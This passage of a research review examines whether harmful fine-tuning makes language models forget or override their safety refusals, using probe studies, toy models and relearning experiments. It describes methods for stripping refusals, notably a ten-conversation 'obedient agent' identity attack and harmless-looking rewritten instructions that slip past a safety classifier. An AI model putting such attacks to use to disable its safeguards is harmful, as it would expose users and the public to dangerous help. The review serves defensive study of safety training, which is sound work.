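Here $W_0$ is a weight matrix before safety training and $\Delta W$ is the change from safety training. Increasing $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 moved the groups further apart. Increasing it beyond 1 made a weakly trained model more resistant to jailbreaks without harming its performance on safe inputs. The same weight change therefore affects both the separation and refusals, although this doesn't show that one causes the other.

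The widening is compatible with the small differences in AUC that Lee and colleagues found. If every activation in the example became twice as long, the separation would double to 16, but the ranking of the inputs, and therefore the AUC, would stay the same. Part of the widening could reflect refusal instead of harm, because Jain and colleagues measured activations from the end of the input onwards, where the model may already be preparing its refusal.

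To find out whether safety training's contribution survives harmful fine-tuning, researchers would need to compare a base model, its chat version and a harmfully fine-tuned copy on the same requests. If the copy's separation between harmful and harmless requests fell to the base model's level, fine-tuning would have removed what safety training added, even though a probe might still work almost perfectly.

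### How far steering answers the objections

Steering experiments provide the best evidence that models use what harmfulness probes detect. Zhao and colleagues found that steering models along a harmfulness direction changed the models' answers about whether a request could cause harm.

However, a direction that represents "sounds dangerous" could change the same answers. The experiments' datasets included AdvBench and Alpaca, and wording alone is enough to tell requests in one from requests in the other. Computing the direction from XSTest's paired requests would reduce this problem. The reply also covers only chat models that had not yet undergone harmful fine-tuning, and it doesn't show whether the direction came from pretraining or safety training.

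Yong and Bach's steering experiment goes further in one respect by restoring refusals in a model that had lost most of them. But that model had lost them through harmless training, so steering still needs to be tested after harmful fine-tuning.

### Controls for a convincing study

A convincing study of recognition after harmful fine-tuning would need five controls. The last column lists the closest examples among the fine-tuning studies.

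| Control | What it checks | Closest use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Matched wording | Whether the probe depends on vocabulary or phrasing | Lee and colleagues took both groups from one collection |
| Unfamiliar data | Whether the probe learned quirks of its training set | Leong and colleagues tested theirs on requests from other sources |
| Word-only baseline | Whether hidden states add anything to the text | Lee and colleagues |
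| Base model | Whether the separation existed before safety training | Lee and colleagues |
| Causal test | Whether the fine-tuned model uses its own harm signal | None that isolates this signal |

Taking harmful and harmless requests from one collection matches their wording only roughly, as the word-based score of 0.834 to 0.846 shows. Closer matching can make a large difference. Mishra and colleagues cite a study by Schwarz in which AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 when harmful and harmless requests were about the same topic. Leong and colleagues wrote pairs that differed in only a few words, but used them to trace information through the original Llama 2. They note that studying only this model limits how far their findings generalise.

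Tian and colleagues' probe experiment doesn't meet these standards. They tested each probe on held-out requests from the same collection it was trained on, and reported neither a word-only baseline nor a comparison with base models. The probes may therefore have reached AUCs above 0.97 by detecting wording, and harmful fine-tuning wouldn't be expected to change how a model represents wording. Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning test has a more basic problem, because they reported scores only for harmful requests.

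Lee and colleagues' fixed probes beat the word-based classifier in 67 of 72 measurements after harmful fine-tuning, but all of these measurements reused the requests that had trained the probes on the original model. In a stricter test on Llama-3.1-8B, with entirely new requests from the same collection, the fixed probes scored 0.824 to 0.942, compared with 0.813 for words alone, so their advantage ranged from almost nothing to substantial. A causal test is still missing. Researchers could run one by steering a fine-tuned model along a harmfulness direction computed from its own hidden states and then asking it about harm.

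## Whether the lost refusals were forgotten or overridden

Even if a causal test showed that a fine-tuned model still uses its own harm signal, the test would not explain why the model stopped refusing. A toy model makes the problem clear. It refuses a request with probability

$$p = \text{sigmoid}(w \times \text{harm} + b), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here harm is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, $w$ is the strength of the link from harm to refusal, and $b$ is the general inclination to refuse any request. A low $b$ therefore means readiness to answer, whereas in the earlier rule $a \times s > b$ a high $b$ did.

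With $w = 4$ and $b = -2$, the model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.88 and a harmless one with probability 0.12. Each of the three changes that could remove a refusal under the earlier rule lowers the probability of refusing a harmful request from 0.88 to 0.12.

| Change | Harmful request refused | Harmless request refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| The model no longer represents harm (always 0) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
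| The link $w$ falls from 4 to 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| The inclination $b$ falls from −2 to −6 | 0.12 | 0.002 |

If a probe still finds the harm value, the model has not lost its representation of harm, but the result is equally consistent with two other explanations for the lost refusals. One is that $w$ has fallen to 0, which means the model has forgotten that harm is a reason to refuse. The other is that $b$ has fallen, in which case harm still counts as a reason to refuse, but a general readiness to comply outweighs it.

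The harmless column can distinguish the two cases. The log-odds of refusal, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, equal $w \times \text{harm} + b$, so subtracting the harmless log-odds from the harmful ones leaves $w$. This difference is still 4 after $b$ falls but is 0 after $w$ falls. So the useful test is whether refusal still varies with harm once refusals have become rare.

Counting refusals may be too coarse to distinguish a weaker link from a lower $b$. With $b = -12$, the probabilities of refusing harmful and harmless requests are about 0.0003 and 0.000006, so a few hundred replies would probably contain no refusals of either kind, even though the link is unchanged. Researchers would need to measure the probability that the model assigns to a refusal for both kinds of request. Tian and colleagues measured a steep fall in the probability of refusal openings, but only on harmful requests, so either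 a weaker link or a lower $b$ could explain their result.

Training may well change both numbers. When the toy model learns to answer a request, the loss is $-\log(1-p)$, whose gradient is $p$ for $b$ and $p \times \text{harm}$ for $w$, so training on harmful requests lowers both by the same amount. By the time the refusal probability reaches 0.12, $w$ has fallen from 4 to 2 and $b$ from −2 to −4. Even in this simple model, harmful fine-tuning causes some forgetting, because the link between harm and refusal is halved, and some overriding, because the general inclination to refuse also drops.

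### Ten refusals and spurious forgetting

Refusals can return after very little training. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on ten conversations that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent, the kind of attack Leong and colleagues also studied. Its refusal rate on AdvBench requests fell from 100 percent to 0. The researchers then had the original model write refusals to ten harmful requests and trained the obedient model on them for ten passes, which brought its refusal rate back to about 99 percent.

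Zheng and colleagues call such a loss spurious forgetting. They argue that a model's performance depends on both its underlying knowledge and its "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task, and that new training often damages only the task alignment. They find it implausible that training on ten conversations could erase safety training that typically uses more than 100,000 examples.

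The researchers got cleaner evidence by using invented facts. They trained a small model on facts about 100,000 fictitious people, such as birthdays and employers, and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they fine-tuned it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent. To find out whether the facts were gone, the researchers retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the old people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100 percent in a copy taken at step 150, and to 96 percent in one taken at the end of the new training. Learning one person's birthday doesn't help a model guess another's, so the model must have kept the facts.

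Refusals differ from biographies because ten refusals of harmful requests illustrate a rule, which is to refuse such requests. A model that still represents harm could learn this rule anew and apply it to all of AdvBench. Unlike the biography experiment, the safety experiment therefore doesn't rule out this kind of new learning.

The 99 percent figure also covers only harmful requests. In the toy model, raising $b$ from −6 to 1 while $w$ stays at 4 raises the refusal probability to 0.99 for harmful requests, but also to 0.73 for harmless ones. The same may have happened here, since the refusals that Zheng and colleagues print include one to "How can I legally evict a tenant?"

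Zheng and colleagues also repeated the attack with the input embeddings and the bottom six of the model's 32 layers frozen, so that training could not change them. The model then answered 1.15 percent of harmful requests, compared with 99.80 percent without freezing. When they froze three layers, it answered 79.61 percent. They take this as a sign that the attack undoes task alignment through the lowest layers. The frozen model may instead have learned less from the ten conversations, since it went on introducing itself as "just an AI".

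In one experiment, they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on eight tasks in turn. Its score for judging the tone of financial statements fell from 37 percent to 0 after it learned to answer science questions, then rose to 62 percent after the next task, arithmetic, without any retraining on the financial task. Arithmetic problems can't have taught the model to judge financial language, so most of this ability must have been there all along.

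### How a common shift hides old facts

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* how knowledge can disappear and come back in this way. They demonstrated the mechanism for facts and did not study refusals.

The researchers trained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people. For each kind of question, such as a person's hometown, group A's answers all came from one half of the possible answers and group B's from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half. Recall of group A's facts fell to 12 percent, partly recovered while the model trained only on the new people, and then slowly declined. In a version whose layers also contained the usual feed-forward networks, recall fell to 53 percent, rose to 93 and later declined to 75.

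The collapse happens because questions about different people resemble each other. In a simplified model, Palit and colleagues represent the question about fact $i$ as

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where $\mu$ is common to all questions, $e_i$ is specific to one fact, and $\alpha$ sets how much the questions have in common. Training on the new people then moves the hidden state $h_a$ of every old fact at a rate of about

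$$\dot{h}_a = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average error signal from the new facts. The new people have different hometowns, so most of what their errors demand cancels out in the average. But all their answers are in the same half, so what remains is a push towards that half, and it moves all the old facts together.

Suppose the model learned, before the new training, that a person's hometown is Boston. It gives Boston a score of 8, Denver (in the same half of the cities) 5, and Lisbon (in the other half) 4. The new training adds 6 to every city in Lisbon's half. Lisbon now wins with 10, but Boston is still ahead of Denver, and subtracting the 6 would restore the right answer. The trained transformer showed this pattern. When it recalled only 12 percent of group A's facts, it still ranked the correct answer first within its half for 86 percent of the group.

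Recall returns because of normalisation, a step that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. If a state has a fact-specific part of 3 and a common shift of 4 at a right angle to it, its length is 5, and rescaling it to length 1 leaves a fact-specific part of 0.6. Without the shift, that part would be 1. Shrinking the fact-specific parts helps with the new people at first, because their parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the right answers, the shift weakens those instead, so training reduces it and the old facts become readable again. Meanwhile, smaller changes that differ from fact to fact build up without being reversed, and these cause the slow decline at the end.

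Interventions support this account. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the score change shared by all old facts about the same attribute, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on text about invented people and tracked its recall of 422 real facts, which fell from 87 to 28 percent after 80 steps. Removing the largest single direction from the update to each weight matrix raised recall to 77 percent, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

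In the toy model of refusal, a common shift would be a fall in $b$, which lowers the log-odds of refusal equally for all requests and leaves the effect of harm unchanged. Lee and colleagues made a similar edit for refusals when they removed the two largest components of the fine-tuning update. But the success of this repair doesn't show whether $b$ or $w$ had fallen, because undoing either change in the weights restores refusals. Palit and colleagues have further evidence for facts, since the intact ranking within each half shows that the unedited model still contained the information.

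A common shift does not always go away by itself. In another run, OLMo learned which companies make certain real products. A product's type is a clue to its maker, so the common direction remained useful throughout. Recall of the old facts was 55 percent after 400 steps and kept falling, although the same edit raised it to 79 percent.

Harmful fine-tuning probably resembles this second case. All the training answers comply, so a general push towards complying helps with each of them from beginning to end. If the mechanism carries over, refusals would stay hidden as long as the harmful training continues.

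### Harmless answers that train against refusal

If a model learns compliance, harmless examples might teach it. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewrote ordinary instructions to make the model more likely to refuse, but kept the original harmless answers. One rewritten instruction is a question about the differences between "two malicious computer programs", and its answer is a plain explanation of viruses and worms. Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, flagged none of the examples. After training on 1,000 of them, Llama-3.1-8B replied without a refusal phrase to 94 percent of AdvBench requests, up from 1 percent.

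The full design crosses whether the model tends to refuse the prompt with whether the training target answers or refuses it. Harmfulness in the table is an average rating from 1 to 5 on AdvBench.

| Prompts | Target answers | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten to attract refusals | Harmfulness 2.82 | Harmfulness 1.00, but the model refuses most harmless requests too |
| Ordinary | Harmfulness 1.13 | Not run |

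If the direction of the training matters, training on refusals should keep the model safe. Wang and colleagues don't accept the score of 1.00 as confirmation of this, though it is consistent with it. A model trained on one fixed refusal gave that refusal to all 520 harmful and all 200 harmless test requests. A model trained on 154 different refusals still refused 66.5 percent of the harmless ones. The model trained to answer had also seen 1,000 different answers, so the targets differed in diversity as well as direction. Wang and colleagues describe this part of the design as "attempted and unresolved".

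A comparison among answering targets is more informative. The researchers rewrote the same 100 questions in four ways, each more likely to prompt a refusal than the last, and paired all four versions with the same answers.

| Rewrites the original model refused | Harmfulness after training |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

Training on the original questions gave 1.00. Each figure comes from a single run, but their order is what learned compliance predicts. Refusals seem to weaken when the model has to answer something it would have refused, and lack of practice alone doesn't seem to be enough. The toy model behaves the same way, because the push on $b$ equals $p$, the probability that the model would have refused.

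Training can also have a narrow effect. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues inserted four alarming keywords into harmless prompts. When they scattered the words, the original model refused 91 percent of the prompts, and training on harmless answers to them raised the attack success rate on AdvBench to 69 percent. When they put the words at the end, the original model refused 94 percent, but the attack success rate after training was only 5 percent. They argue that the model can learn to ignore words in a fixed position without losing its other refusals.

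During this training, keywords at the end of the prompt first made the smaller Llama-3.2-3B refuse fewer harmful requests, but the model regained much of its refusal behaviour as training continued. A general push towards answering would have become unnecessary once the model had learned to ignore the keywords. This could therefore be the refusal counterpart of the collapse and recovery of facts, although so far the resemblance is only in behaviour.

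These results are good evidence that models learn to comply. Whether the link from harm to refusal survives is a separate question, and the refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B allow a rough version of the log-odds test for it.

| Requests | Refused before | Refused after | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (AdvBench) | 99% | 6% | −7.3 |
| Harmless, rewritten to attract refusals | 34.2% | 1.9% | −3.3 |
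| Harmless, ordinary | 3.0% | 3.5% | +0.2 |

A fall in $b$ alone would lower the log-odds by the same amount in every row. The log-odds instead fall more in rows where the requests look more harmful, as they would if $w$ fell. After training, the model refuses harmful requests only slightly more often than ordinary ones, and with 200 ordinary requests the difference could be due to chance.

This calculation suggests that the link weakened, but it's rough. Wang and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot", and ordinary replies sometimes contain such phrases for other reasons. If that accounts for the 3 percent, the count would not show a real fall in refusals of ordinary requests. The rewritten prompts were also the training data, so the model had direct practice in answering them. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured the probability of the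 reply "I can't fulfill that request." to each rewritten prompt. Repeating this measurement after fine-tuning, on harmful and ordinary requests, would give a much better estimate of $w$.

### Traces of harmful training under later safety training

Evidence from training in the opposite order suggests that a new policy needn't erase an old one. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained two copies each of Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. One copy received only safety training, on 1,000 refusals and other safe replies. The other first trained on harmful answers to the same 1,000 prompts, then received identical safety training. Both copies then had attack success rates below 0.5 percent on HarmBench.

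To look for internal differences, the researchers translated hidden states into words using a method called a Jacobian lens. It estimates how a change in a middle layer would affect the final layer, and uses that estimate to find the words the state most strongly promotes. They took the top 20 words at four points in each reply. A language model that wasn't told which copy the words came from then judged whether each word named a harmful goal relevant to the request or a means of achieving it. For example, one 4-billion-parameter model with the harmful history had "phishing" among its top words while refusing a request. After 200 more harmful examples, it used the word in a harmful reply to the same request.

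The average difference between the two training histories was small. The copies with earlier harmful training had about 0.11 more such words per list of 20 at 4 billion parameters, and about 0.07 more at the other two sizes. The difference was larger in the middle and later layers and reached 0.26 in one layer of the 4-billion-parameter model. At 7 billion parameters, the copies with earlier harmful training had fewer such words for cyber abuse and for abuse aimed at people's identities.

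These copies had also had more training. A third copy, trained on 1,000 harmless answers before the safety training, would show whether the harmful content caused the difference. Still, two models that refuse equally often can differ internally because of their training history.

Earlier safety training may leave similar traces under later harmful training, but they would be harder to detect with the lens. The lens is used to find specific words, such as the names of methods and targets, which are common in harmful answers. Refusals contain little specific content. Safety training mainly adds a rule about when to refuse, and counting hazardous words can't show whether a model has kept that rule.

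### The case for each reading

The obedient-agent attack best supports the idea that a model learns compliance on top of retained knowledge. Its ten training conversations teach a new role and contain little or nothing harmful. After training on them, Llama 2 began its replies with "Of course" and announced that it was an obedient agent, so it had clearly learned something new. Leong and colleagues found that their fixed probe still worked after this kind of attack. In the experiments with rewritten prompts, refusals weakened most when training rewarded the model for answering prompts it would have refused. But all of this would also be true if learning to comply had damaged the link between the retained knowledge and refusal.

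The case for a forgotten link rests on signs that refusals no longer depend on harmfulness. The log-odds in the rewritten-prompt experiment suggest this, as does Tian and colleagues' finding that harmfully fine-tuned models refused many harmless requests but few harmful ones. A fall in $b$ would have made refusals rarer for both kinds of request. Training against harmfulness probes made models safer but brought back hardly any refusals, which also suggests a forgotten link. However, refusals returned when Lee and colleagues inserted the original model's hidden states into a fine-tuned copy, so at least the later part of the link had survived.

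That same experiment is among the better evidence for a temporary loss of access, in which the whole refusal mechanism is still stored but no longer receives the right input. This reading also has a detailed explanation of how access is lost, but only for facts. Of the three readings, only this one predicts that refusals can return without training on refusals, and the partial recovery in the keyword experiment fits that prediction. This reading's weakness is that harmful fine-tuning keeps rewarding compliance, so the loss may be temporary only in the sense that someone could reverse it.

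Learned compliance and loss of access may be the same thing, because the model learns a general push towards answering, and that push would also make refusals inaccessible. In the toy model, both are a fall in $b$. But a common shift should shrink once it stops helping with the training examples, while a new habit of complying might stay. A forgotten link is an alternative to both, because it means that $w$ has fallen.

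### Relearning speed as a test

In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found that he could relearn a list of syllables faster than he had first learned it, even when he seemed to have forgotten it. He called the difference savings:

$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{\text{effort to relearn}}{\text{effort to learn the first time}}$$

Palit and colleagues note that neural networks show savings too. Suppose a model that once refused needs ten example refusals to refuse reliably again, while a comparable model that never refused needs 200. The savings are 0.95, so some of the old training must have survived. If both models need ten, the savings are zero, and the quick recovery shows only that refusing is easy to learn.

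The recovery of Llama 2 after ten refusals gives the numerator of this fraction but not the denominator, which could well be small. Base models already represent much of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, so a model that has never refused may only have to connect that difference to a few stock phrases. Refusing everything is even easier to learn. In Wang and colleagues' run with one fixed refusal, the training loss was close to zero after a single pass through the data.

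Yang and colleagues made the full comparison, though for harmful behaviour. They gave both copies of each model the same harmful training and measured the attack success rate on HarmBench as training progressed. The table shows averages over three runs for models with 4 billion parameters.

| Harmful examples | No earlier harmful training | Earlier harmful training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
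| 200 | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| 400 | 36.1% | 45.9% |
| 600 | 37.2% | 44.4% |
| 800 | 43.6% | 43.4% |
| 1,000 | 40.7% | 41.0% |

The copy previously trained on harmful answers reached about the same level after 200 examples as the other copy did after 800, which would be savings of roughly 0.75. After 200 examples, the gap between the copies was about 7 percentage points with 0.5 billion parameters and 4 points with 7 billion, where it was smaller than the variation between runs. Part of the advantage may come from memory of particular texts, because both rounds of training used harmful answers from the same set of 1,000. But the HarmBench requests were different, so whatever the model remembered also affected its behaviour more widely.

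Savings, meaning faster relearning, would show that earlier training had left a trace, but not where. In the toy model, relearning speed can't distinguish an intact link from a missing one. When the model trains on refusing harmful requests, the size of each update depends only on its current probability of refusing them. That probability is 0.12 whether the link is missing ($w$ has fallen to 0) or intact ($b$ has fallen to −6), so both versions return to 0.88 in the same number of steps.

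By the end, the two models treat harmless requests very differently. In the model that represents harm, each step raises $w$ and $b$ equally, so both rise by 2. In the model that doesn't, only $b$ can rise, and it has to rise by 4.

| What had changed | $w$ and $b$ after relearning | Harmful request refused | Harmless request refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm no longer represented | 4 and 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
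| Link $w$ had fallen to 0 | 2 and 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Inclination $b$ had fallen to −6 | 6 and −4 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

A model with an intact link would therefore become selective again as soon as its refusals returned, even if it saw no harmless requests during the retraining, whereas a model that had lost the link would at first refuse many harmless requests too. The difference would be less sharp in a real model, which has far more than two numbers to adjust, but it suggests measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests early in the retraining.

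The experiment proposed earlier for testing probe training could also help answer this question. It uses two copies of a base model and first teaches only one of them to refuse. After the harmful fine-tuning, researchers would train both copies on the same ten refusals instead of against probes, testing them on harmful and harmless requests every few steps. If the copy that used to refuse learned faster and refused mainly harmful requests from the start, much of its original link between recognizing harm and refusing would have survived. If it learned faster but refused indiscriminately, it might have kept little more than the wording of a refusal. If the two copies behaved alike, the return of Llama 2's refusals after ten examples would not be evidence that the model had kept anything from its safety training.
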